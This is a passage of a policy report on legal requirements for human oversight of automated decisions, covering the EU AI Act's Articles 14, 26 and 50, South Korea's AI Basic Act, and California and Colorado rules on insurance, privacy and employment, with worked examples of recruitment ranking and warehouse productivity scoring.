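On 12 November, The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidelines a draft. Even the final version will only set out the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree. If the interpretation holds, providers may instead try to describe a ranking tool as preparatory. The rule on profiling limits this, because software that evaluates individual applicants usually profiles them.

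### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs, and the amendments of July 2026 left their wording unchanged.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The duty does not require a person to approve each output. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, notes in its guide to the article that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A system with a human on the loop can therefore comply, although Article 22 of the GDPR may separately restrict the decisions it makes.

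Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight adds protection to a system that should already be sound.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a warning that the software could not read part of a CV, and could instruct the deployer to reread every tenth rejected application.

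Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever explanation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
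- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

These abilities overlap with the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues derived. Points (a) and (c) concern what the overseer knows, and points (d) and (e) concern the overseer's power to change the result. Point (b) supports self-control only to the extent that knowing about a bias helps someone resist it. Article 14 does not cover the fourth condition, an intention to reduce the risk, which a provider could hardly build into software.

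Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. These identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. (Unlocking a phone with one's face doesn't count, because the phone only checks a claimed identity.) A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned supporters, the stadium could not turn her away because of the match alone, or because one employee had confirmed it.

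This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop, and its premise is that a second checker will catch what the first one misses. Recital 73 of the Act limits the burden by allowing the person operating the system to be one of the two checkers. It may also be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people had confirmed the match, but not how carefully they had checked it.

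The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Other provisions still forbid the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a system. But the word "solely" creates the same problem as in data protection law, since one officer's quick look at the match might be enough to comply.

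### Article 26: what the deployer must arrange

A provider can build in an override button, but the deployer chooses who oversees the system. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms, but they resemble the AEPD's criteria for human intervention under the GDPR. Support could include enough time and protection from reprisals, both of which the Polish job centre clerks lacked. However, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

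Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to believe that using it as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the Act does not generally require the logs to show how long an overseer spent on a case, a detail the Amsterdam court lacked in the Uber case.

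An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, and must tell applicants if such a system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and certain private deployers, such as banks that score credit applicants, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will put the oversight measures into practice. The duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published the draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

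Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader because it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It has applied since February 2025, but lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that they must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy. The new article adds that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the same wording in *AI literacy*. Some advice to employers is out of date, and The Legal 500 still describes a duty to ensure adequate literacy.

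The amendment does not lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk systems. Article 26 requires that overseers have the necessary competence and training, so an employer cannot comply just by offering a course. Until December 2027, however, an employer that uses a ranking tool has only the weaker duty in Article 4.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

A retail chain that receives 400 applications for jobs as store manager might buy software that ranks them and shows the recruiter the top 40. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The software extracts information from each CV and the job description, converts both into numbers and scores how closely they match. It then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. An early mistake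 can be hard to see later. If the software misreads a two-column CV and loses five years of experience, the recruiter sees only a low score.

The Act does not prescribe particular features or working arrangements. The table gives examples of what the software company and the retailer could do to support each ability in Article 14(4).

| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the provider could build | What the employer could arrange |
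|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool and notice faults | Documentation of the kinds of CV it handles badly, and an alert when it cannot read a file | Training on this particular tool, and a person to whom the recruiter can report odd rankings |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the score | Enough time to form a view first |
| Interpret a score | The main factors behind it, and a warning that 82 out of 100 is not an 82% chance of success | A recruiter who knows what a store manager does |
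| Set a ranking aside | A control for adding any of the 400 applicants to the shortlist | Authority to use that control without a manager's approval |
| Stop the tool | A button that halts the ranking and leaves every application open | Staff who can read applications without it |

The fourth row matters most in this case. If the recruiter sees only the 40 applicants on the shortlist, she can reject someone the software overrated but cannot reconsider anyone it underrated. If the software wrongly excluded 18 of the other 360, a recruiter who opens 20 of those 360 files at random will find one of the 18 on average. She will miss the other 17, but one clear mistake may be enough for the employer to question the ranking and look further. At five minutes a file, the sample takes an hour and forty minutes, and the employer must allow that time. If nobody looks at any of the 360, their rejections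 may also be solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

Many providers now build such tools on a general-purpose model from another company. The provider of the recruitment tool remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the other company may not disclose how its model works. Punzi and colleagues argue that this missing information makes the tool harder for the employer to oversee. A recruiter cannot interpret a score properly if even the provider does not know what produced it. For their paper, academics worked with an Italian bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers. They applied the questions to a simplified example and left a quantitative evaluation for later. The weakness in oversight is plausible, but the paper does not measure how many errors recruiters miss because of it.

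### Fines and dates

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the rule in Article 16 that providers must make their high-risk systems comply with the section of the Act that contains Article 14. Under Article 99, a provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure. The larger maximum of €35 million or 7%, which often appears in advice to employers, applies to prohibited practices such as emotion recognition at work. Article 99 does not attach these fines to breaches of Article 4.

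National authorities will do most of the enforcement. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur will supervise compliance and receive complaints, while the financial regulator BaFin will be responsible for AI in regulated financial services. Providers of recruitment tools and most other systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance before selling them, without an outside inspector.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the pending proposal on data protection, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring,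 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on its own confirmation that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore start to apply even if the standard on oversight is unfinished.

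Many systems already in use may stay outside the rules for much longer. A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If our retailer's ranking tool goes on sale in 2026 and changes little, the provider's duties under Article 14 and the retailer's under Article 26 may never apply to it. This open-ended exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. Providers update software often, and the Act leaves room for argument about which updates are significant. Companies that want to keep the exemption may have a reason to postpone a redesign that would make oversight easier.

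### The unfinished standard

Companies that want more detail than Article 14 offers will look to harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting these standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each published standard and decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, authorities presume that a system is lawful if it complies with a listed standard, and the burden is on them to prove otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but this presumption makes it attractive, especially to providers that assess their own systems.

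In December 2025, AESIA still listed the draft standard on oversight as prEN 18229-1, which also covered logging and transparency. Human oversight has since moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) plans to adopt the European text unchanged and registered its own project on 11 March 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The registered stage, "new project approved", refers to Serbia's procedure, not the European draft's progress, but the project's recent start suggests that the European draft was still at an early stage that spring. The Commission expected the first AI Act standards to appear in 2026 but gave no date for this one.

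The Serbian entry describes a document with terms, requirements and guidance on transparency and human oversight for every sector. The document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard with that scope could specify what an interface must display or how a provider should test it with users, but it is much less likely to set how many files a retailer may give a recruiter each day.

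The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, according to a Commission text in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These guidelines could explain what "necessary support" means in practice.

### When human review replaces a label

One of the Act's rules on human involvement, Article 50(4), has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. They do not have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the provision.

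The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the substance, for example after checking the facts. Checking only spelling or grammar counts as neither. Whoever holds editorial responsibility has the ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

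Suppose a city council uses AI to write a summary of its budget for residents. The council must label the summary if a press officer only corrects the punctuation before posting it. It doesn't need the label if a finance officer with the power to reject the text checks the figures against the accounts, and the council takes legal responsibility for the text. The exemption covers only text, so a realistic AI-generated video of the mayor needs a disclosure even if an editor has approved it.

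Human review does remove a duty here, unlike in the classification of high-risk systems. A publisher that wants to avoid a label therefore has a reason to claim that someone reviewed the text, an incentive similar to the one in data protection law. The Commission's definition excludes the most cursory kind of review, and a publisher that fails to label can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But readers don't see the review, so someone who finds no label on the budget summary cannot tell whether a person wrote it, an expert checked it or the council ignored the rule.

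The Commission's full guidelines on Article 50 appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) finds that several of their tests depend on whether someone exercised real control. The law firm adds that a label shows how a text was made, but not whether it is true or who is responsible for it. That is a good argument for the exemption, since careful review and a legally responsible publisher may protect readers better than a label.

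### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about Article 14 is that it requires oversight to be possible but does not require anyone to show that it works. The provider must enable the recruiter to override a ranking, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many bad rankings recruiters correct. Recruiters could approve almost every error even if the tool had clear documentation, a warning about automation bias and a working override control. Ben Green's argument that the promise of oversight can legitimise flawed systems would then apply, because the employer could point to oversight that complied with the law but did little to protect applicants.

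Defenders of the article can answer that it requires effective oversight and defines its aim as preventing or minimising risk. A feature that nobody can use successfully arguably does not meet that requirement. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems to find suitable ways to manage their risks, and both provider and deployer must monitor a system after its release. An authority could use these provisions to demand evidence that oversight works. A fixed target would also be impractical, because an acceptable rate of missed errors for an insulin pump would make little sense for a recruitment tool, and the provider cannot test every future customer's staff.

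This reply shows that the law can be interpreted strictly, but authorities may not adopt that interpretation. Their choice could depend on the standard. If it requires tests in which users face wrong outputs, providers will have to show how often users catch them. If it requires only certain features, a provider that includes them will be presumed to conform, and the authority will have to prove that the oversight is ineffective.

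Point (b) of Article 14(4) calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not reduce the bias. A recruiter may know that people trust scores too readily and still read a CV more harshly after seeing a low one. She may also have no time to act on what she knows. Experiments can test whether recruiters and lenders notice unfair recommendations, which a warning on a screen does not guarantee.

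Awareness is only one of the five abilities, and the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse offers another way to address over-reliance. It covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A provider that sells a tool on the condition that recruiters examine each application can easily foresee that busy recruiters will just accept the ranking. If such careless acceptance counts as misuse, which no court has yet had to decide, Article 14(2) obliges the provider to do something about the behaviour as well as mention it, perhaps by hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. AESIA also lists a measure called "forced error" under awareness. The name suggests planting mistakes to see whether overseers notice, and an employer would learn far more from that than from a signed training certificate.

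Critics also object that Article 14 places the main duty on a company that does not control the workplace. No interface would have changed the volume targets that management set for Robodebt staff. The software company in our example does not know how many files the retailer will give each recruiter, or whether managers will criticise recruiters for overriding the ranking.

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for authority and support. The provider could also have some influence, because it may identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the software company's instructions said that one recruiter should assess no more than 60 applications a day, a retailer that ignored the limit could face a fine. But providers have little commercial reason to write such a limit, because most customers buy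 ranking software to save recruiters' time. National governments may be better placed to act, since the Act lets them adopt laws, and encourage or allow collective agreements, that protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. Such rules would have to come from labour law rather than the design of the tool, but they could give a recruiter the time and job security to disagree with the software.

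### South Korea's shorter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers human oversight much more briefly. Businesses that develop "high-impact" AI, or offer products and services that use it, must provide for human management and supervision, as well as risk management, explanations, user protection and documentation. High-impact uses include health care, energy, hiring and loan assessment, so a recruitment tool could fall under both laws. The Korean statute does not list the abilities an overseer must have or require two people to confirm a biometric match, and it leaves the details to government rules and guidance. Its sanctions are also far milder. The government can order a business to correct a breach and, if the business ignores the order, fine it up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry in charge announced a grace period of at least a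 year for fines. But the Korean duty already applies, whereas European providers and deployers have until at least December 2027 to comply with theirs.

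## California: who must decide, review or corroborate

California's lawmakers and regulators have defined the human role differently for different kinds of decision. A health insurance law that has applied since January 2025 requires a licensed clinician to make the decision. Under the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, a company avoids extra duties if a reviewer analyses the case and has the authority to change the result. An employment law that applies from July 2027 requires a human to corroborate a decision to discipline or dismiss someone if the employer relied primarily on software.

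### Health insurance: a clinician decides

Health insurers in the United States check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, sometimes after the patient has already had it. California's SB 1120, which its supporters call the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars AI systems and other algorithms from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

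Insurers may still use software to prepare a case. The tool must take account of the patient's own clinical information and can't rely only on group data. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. No refusal can take effect without a clinician, which makes the clinician a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms.

California had reserved such denials for licensed professionals long before SB 1120. Two controversies in 2023 help explain why lawmakers thought this was not enough.

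In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. It checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the system prepared a denial and a Cigna doctor signed it, often in a batch with many others. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

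Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx used simple sorting technology rather than AI, sped up payment for routine tests, and denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. But patients may still have to pay for tests they have already had. The 1.2-second figure is strong evidence that doctors did not read patients' files, but it does not show that the denials were wrong, because an insurance policy may exclude some procedures whatever the file contains.

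Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it let an algorithm make decisions that its doctors should have made. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The insurance terms assigned decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge accepted as plausible the patients' claim that signing off an algorithm's results did not satisfy those terms. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide how Cigna's doctors had worked.

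The other controversy concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company. It compares a patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients to predict how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth used it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of federal health insurance for older people. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Even as an average over many patients, such a target would give staff a strong reason to follow the prediction, whatever formal authority they had to depart from it.

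The families of two deceased members sued in Minnesota the same month. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and that reviewers reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed. They present this as the tool's error rate, but they also claim that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But many others may have been too ill to appeal a wrong decision, so the small number of appeals doesn't show that the system worked well.

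UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide for planning care and says that its physicians decide according to Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces state law. He let the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, proceed because members' plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case then moved into discovery, where each side must disclose evidence. Neither this ruling nor the one in California established that an insurer had let software decide, and both companies deny wrongdoing.

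Every PxDx denial had a licensed doctor's name on it, so requiring a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. SB 1120 also requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the law doesn't set a minimum time per case or require insurers to publish how long their doctors take, so the public might again have to rely on leaked documents to learn review times.

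SB 1120 also leaves out many patients. Federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage, including the plans in the nH Predict case, and prevents states from regulating the many employer health plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds. Federal guidance from 2024 allows Medicare Advantage insurers to use algorithms as an aid, but not to end a patient's stay solely because the predicted number of days has run out.

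A newer law, AB 1979, applies a similar idea to treatment. It forbids hospitals and clinics to let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, so AI may advise but not decide. CalChamber's *Chamber Efforts Yield Success on Cost Drivers* (2026) reports that the state's chamber of commerce dropped its opposition after amendments eased the bill's oversight requirements and replaced its liability provisions. A ban on replacing judgement is hard to enforce because a doctor who accepts every AI suggestion still appears to be exercising judgement, and clinicians sometimes follow AI advice that is wrong.

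### The privacy rules: a reviewer who can change the result

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) enforces the state's consumer privacy law, which also protects employees and job applicants. The agency's rules on automated decision-making technology impose duties on businesses that make significant decisions without a human decision-maker, much as the GDPR does, but they do not require businesses to use one. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Inside Privacy adds that the date also applies to technology already in use.

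The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three conditions, which the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes from the regulations:

- **Knowledge.** The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision.
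- **Analysis.** The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three are necessary. A bank employee who reads an applicant's whole file but can't overturn the credit score lacks authority. An employee who can overturn the score but doesn't know what it measures lacks the necessary knowledge. An experienced manager with full authority who approves a batch of refusals without opening the files has not done the analysis.

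If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, the business must explain the technology's purpose and how its output will affect the decision before using the technology. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human. The reviewer of an appeal must consider the information the person submits, know how to interpret the output and have the authority to change the decision, according to the National Law Review. The business must confirm receipt of the appeal within ten business days.

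If the reviewer meets all the conditions, these duties don't apply to the technology. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this the "human involvement" exception. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it creates an incentive to add a token reviewer. But California's conditions are in binding regulations, while those of the EU's authorities are in guidelines, so it is easier to argue in California that a particular reviewer does not qualify. California's regulations still don't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload.

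The employment law firm Littler lists seven kinds of decision to which employers will need to apply the test: hiring, allocation of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* lists exceptions to the right to opt out for hiring and for decisions on work and pay. An applicant rejected by software may therefore have no right to opt out or appeal, while an employee dismissed by software can expect one or the other. The privacy law does not apply to small employers or non-profit organisations. According to another Littler article, it mainly covers businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million and those that process large volumes of personal data.

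An earlier CPPA draft was much broader because it also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. A manager who read the file but based the decision on the score would still have triggered the duties. The agency dropped this provision in May 2025. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency also deleted language on evaluating the need for human involvement from the risk assessment rules.

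In a letter opposing the employment law, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Workday, says commenters had warned the CPPA of a loophole for employers who rely heavily on automated systems but keep a nominal human reviewer. The CPPA declined to widen the definition, saying it wanted to concentrate on riskier uses and make the rules simpler for businesses to follow. The Business Software Alliance defends that choice and points out that rubber-stamping does not satisfy the conditions.

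That defence is a correct reading of the text, but in practice the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers qualify. If it decides they do, the people affected get no notice about the technology and may never know there was anything to dispute. The narrower definition also leaves out managers who do a proper review but still give the score more weight than everything else. California's new employment law covers some of those cases.

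### SB 947: a human corroborates

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. "Automated decision system" covers software that uses statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. A productivity score or an attendance tracker could qualify.

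If an employer relies primarily on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

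When the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, state that a human corroborated the output, and name someone the employee can contact. The employee may then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

The reviewer has considerable formal power, because the employer cannot use a score that the reviewer concludes is misleading. But unlike the privacy rules, the law does not require the reviewer to know how to interpret the score. Nor does it require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it, but it is unclear whether this protects a reviewer who keeps rejecting the software's findings. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the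 bill, described a modest aim in the California Senate's *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on 'robobosses'?*, where he objected to machines firing people "without human beings at least looking at that record".

### A packer with a low productivity score

A warehouse might score its packers by the number of parcels they scan per hour, with a target of 60. One packer scans 1,680 parcels in a 40-hour week, or 42 an hour, and the software recommends dismissing her. It has no record that her supervisor sent her to unload lorries for 12 of those hours. She met the target in the 28 hours she spent packing, when she scanned 60 parcels an hour.

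The result depends on what her employer does next. The table assumes that the company is large enough for the privacy rules to apply.

| What the employer does | Under SB 947 | Under the privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the software dismiss her without anyone looking | Unlawful | An automated decision, which requires prior notice and an opt-out or appeal |
| Has a manager recalculate the score from the scanner log | Arguably lawful, if the employer also sends the written notice | Probably still an automated decision, because the manager ignored the rota |
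| Has a manager compare the log with the rota | The manager finds the missing 12 hours, so the employer may not use the score | Human involvement, so the duties do not apply |
| Dismisses her for low output and lateness, and calls the score a minor factor | No corroboration or notice, if the employer did not rely primarily on the score | Depends on what the manager knew, reviewed and could change |

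A manager who only recalculates the score will get 42 again, because the scanner log is accurate. The error is one of omission, and the manager cannot find what is missing by checking the same data. Yet the law allows the reviewer to use the data behind the output "or" other information. It therefore does not require other evidence, such as performance reviews, although PYMNTS reports that it does.

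Checking the same data could still reveal that the software had credited the packer's scans to a colleague or counted a day of sick leave as work. But a court might decide that recalculating a number does not "corroborate" it, since the word usually implies support from a separate source. Her lawyer could also argue that an employer who ignored the rota had no basis for treating the score as complete.

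The bill's history makes that interpretation harder to defend. The version described in the California Legislature's *SB 947* required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information if an employer used an output even to "assist" in a decision. By June, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature, this requirement applied only to employers that relied primarily on the output. The final text drops the independent investigation and allows the reviewer to use the system's own data. A court could reasonably infer that lawmakers lowered the requirement on purpose.

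The wording also gives an employer little reason to look further than it must. If a reviewer checks the rota and concludes that the score is misleading, the employer can no longer use the score.

### What "primarily" might mean

The duties to corroborate and to send a notice depend on whether the employer relied "primarily" on the system, but the law does not define "primarily". The National Law Review expects litigation over the word, and the Business Software Alliance complained before the bill passed that it was undefined.

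Suppose the packer was also late twice, which would normally earn her a warning. One way to apply the test is to ask whether she would have lost her job without the score. She would not have, so by that measure the employer relied primarily on it. Another way is to ask how much weight the manager gave each factor. If the dismissal form lists a weight of 40% for the score and a combined 60% for lateness and attitude, the employer can say the score was not the primary reason. An employer that wanted to avoid the duties could therefore look for minor complaints to add to the file.

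To prevent this, SB 947 places the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that an automated system was used, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. This rule is sensible because, as the Uber case illustrated, only the employer has the records. However, the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law concerns discipline and termination. "Deactivation", which means removing a worker's access to a platform, seems to be left over from an earlier draft. An employer might argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone, though the National Law Review reads the clause as covering dismissals.

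The packer also has to learn that the warehouse used a score. An employer that decides, by its own reading of "primarily", that it did not rely primarily on a score has no duty to send the notice. She might then never have a reason to complain, and the employer's reading would probably go unchallenged.

The civil penalty is small, at $500 per violation. A company that dismissed 100 people without corroboration would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. The state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages, which could cost far more. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages themselves, but the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed this right. The National Law Review still predicts that employees will try to bring claims under a separate state law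 that lets them enforce the Labor Code.

The same summaries show other cuts. The bill once covered "workers", including independent contractors, and decisions to deactivate them, and it gave them a copy of their data from the previous 12 months. The final law, which Kobie (2026) reports on in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, covers only employees and gives them a description of their data. SB 947 would not help drivers like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam if they were independent contractors, although the privacy rules do cover contractors.

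The law also does not apply to employees under a collective agreement that explicitly waives it, sets their pay and working conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management. A strong union might negotiate better safeguards than the law offers, such as a hearing before dismissal.

### Why the broader bill failed in 2025

McNerney had tried a year earlier with SB 7, which Newsom vetoed on 13 October 2025. That bill also banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a human reviewer when they relied primarily on it. But according to a comparison in the National Law Review, SB 7 applied to nearly all employment decisions, from hiring to job assignments, covered independent contractors and generally required employers to tell workers before using a system.

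Newsom's veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reprints, accepted that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers. He objected that the vetoed bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools and did not directly address misuse. He also thought some of its restrictions were too broad, including a ban on employers using customer ratings as the main data for an automated system. He considered such ratings a useful way to reward good employees. He pointed out that the privacy rules would partly cover discipline and dismissal, and wanted to see how well they worked before adding more legislation.

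Employers had made similar arguments, as had Choi (2025), a state senator, who complained in a letter asking for the veto that the bill regulated low-risk uses and cases where a human was already involved in the decision. CalChamber (2025) thanked the governor for stopping what it called a "sweeping approach" and promised to work on a more targeted one.

A coalition that included Uber, Lyft and the chamber of commerce still opposed the narrower SB 947. They told the Assembly committee in June 2026 that compliance would be expensive, that any misstep could expose even the smallest employers to litigation, and that the bill would discourage the development of tools that might reduce bias. The Business Software Alliance objected mainly that a single dismissal could fall under the state's anti-discrimination regulations, the privacy rules and SB 947, each with its own definition of the technology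 and its own trigger.

The packer's case supports the complaint about overlap. The same review can satisfy one set of rules but not the other, so a company's lawyers would have to analyse both. The objection about cost is less convincing against the final text. An employer that relies mainly on a score to dismiss someone must ask one person to check it and must send one notice, and most employers would want some check anyway before a dismissal that the employee could contest in court.

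The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued with its allies that software was already making such decisions. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, including raises, layoffs and dismissals. A fifth of that group, or 12% of all the managers, let AI make final decisions without human input. The unions also pointed to Amazon warehouses, where they said algorithmic speed quotas had led workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures.

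The survey suggests that decisions without any human are not rare, but it relies on managers' reports and does not show how many of the decisions were wrong. The Amazon example concerns the pace of work, which SB 947 barely regulates. A warehouse could keep a quota that causes injuries, as long as a human corroborated the score before the warehouse dismissed anyone for missing the quota. The committee gives an example closer to the law's purpose, in which delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off. A person who watched the footage could have corrected the mistake, but SB 947 would require that review only if the employer used the score to discipline or dismiss the driver, and losing a bonus may not count as discipline.

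### Colorado's right to human review

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It gave people a right to appeal against an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, to have a human review it. Unlike the similar human appeal in California's privacy rules, this right did not depend on whether a person had taken part in the original decision. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, but in May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower statute, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement appears to keep a right to human review, but only as far as review is commercially reasonable. If so, a company could refuse a review because of its cost, even where a person could easily carry it out.

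## Experiments with recruiters and lenders: correcting an AI and feeling in control

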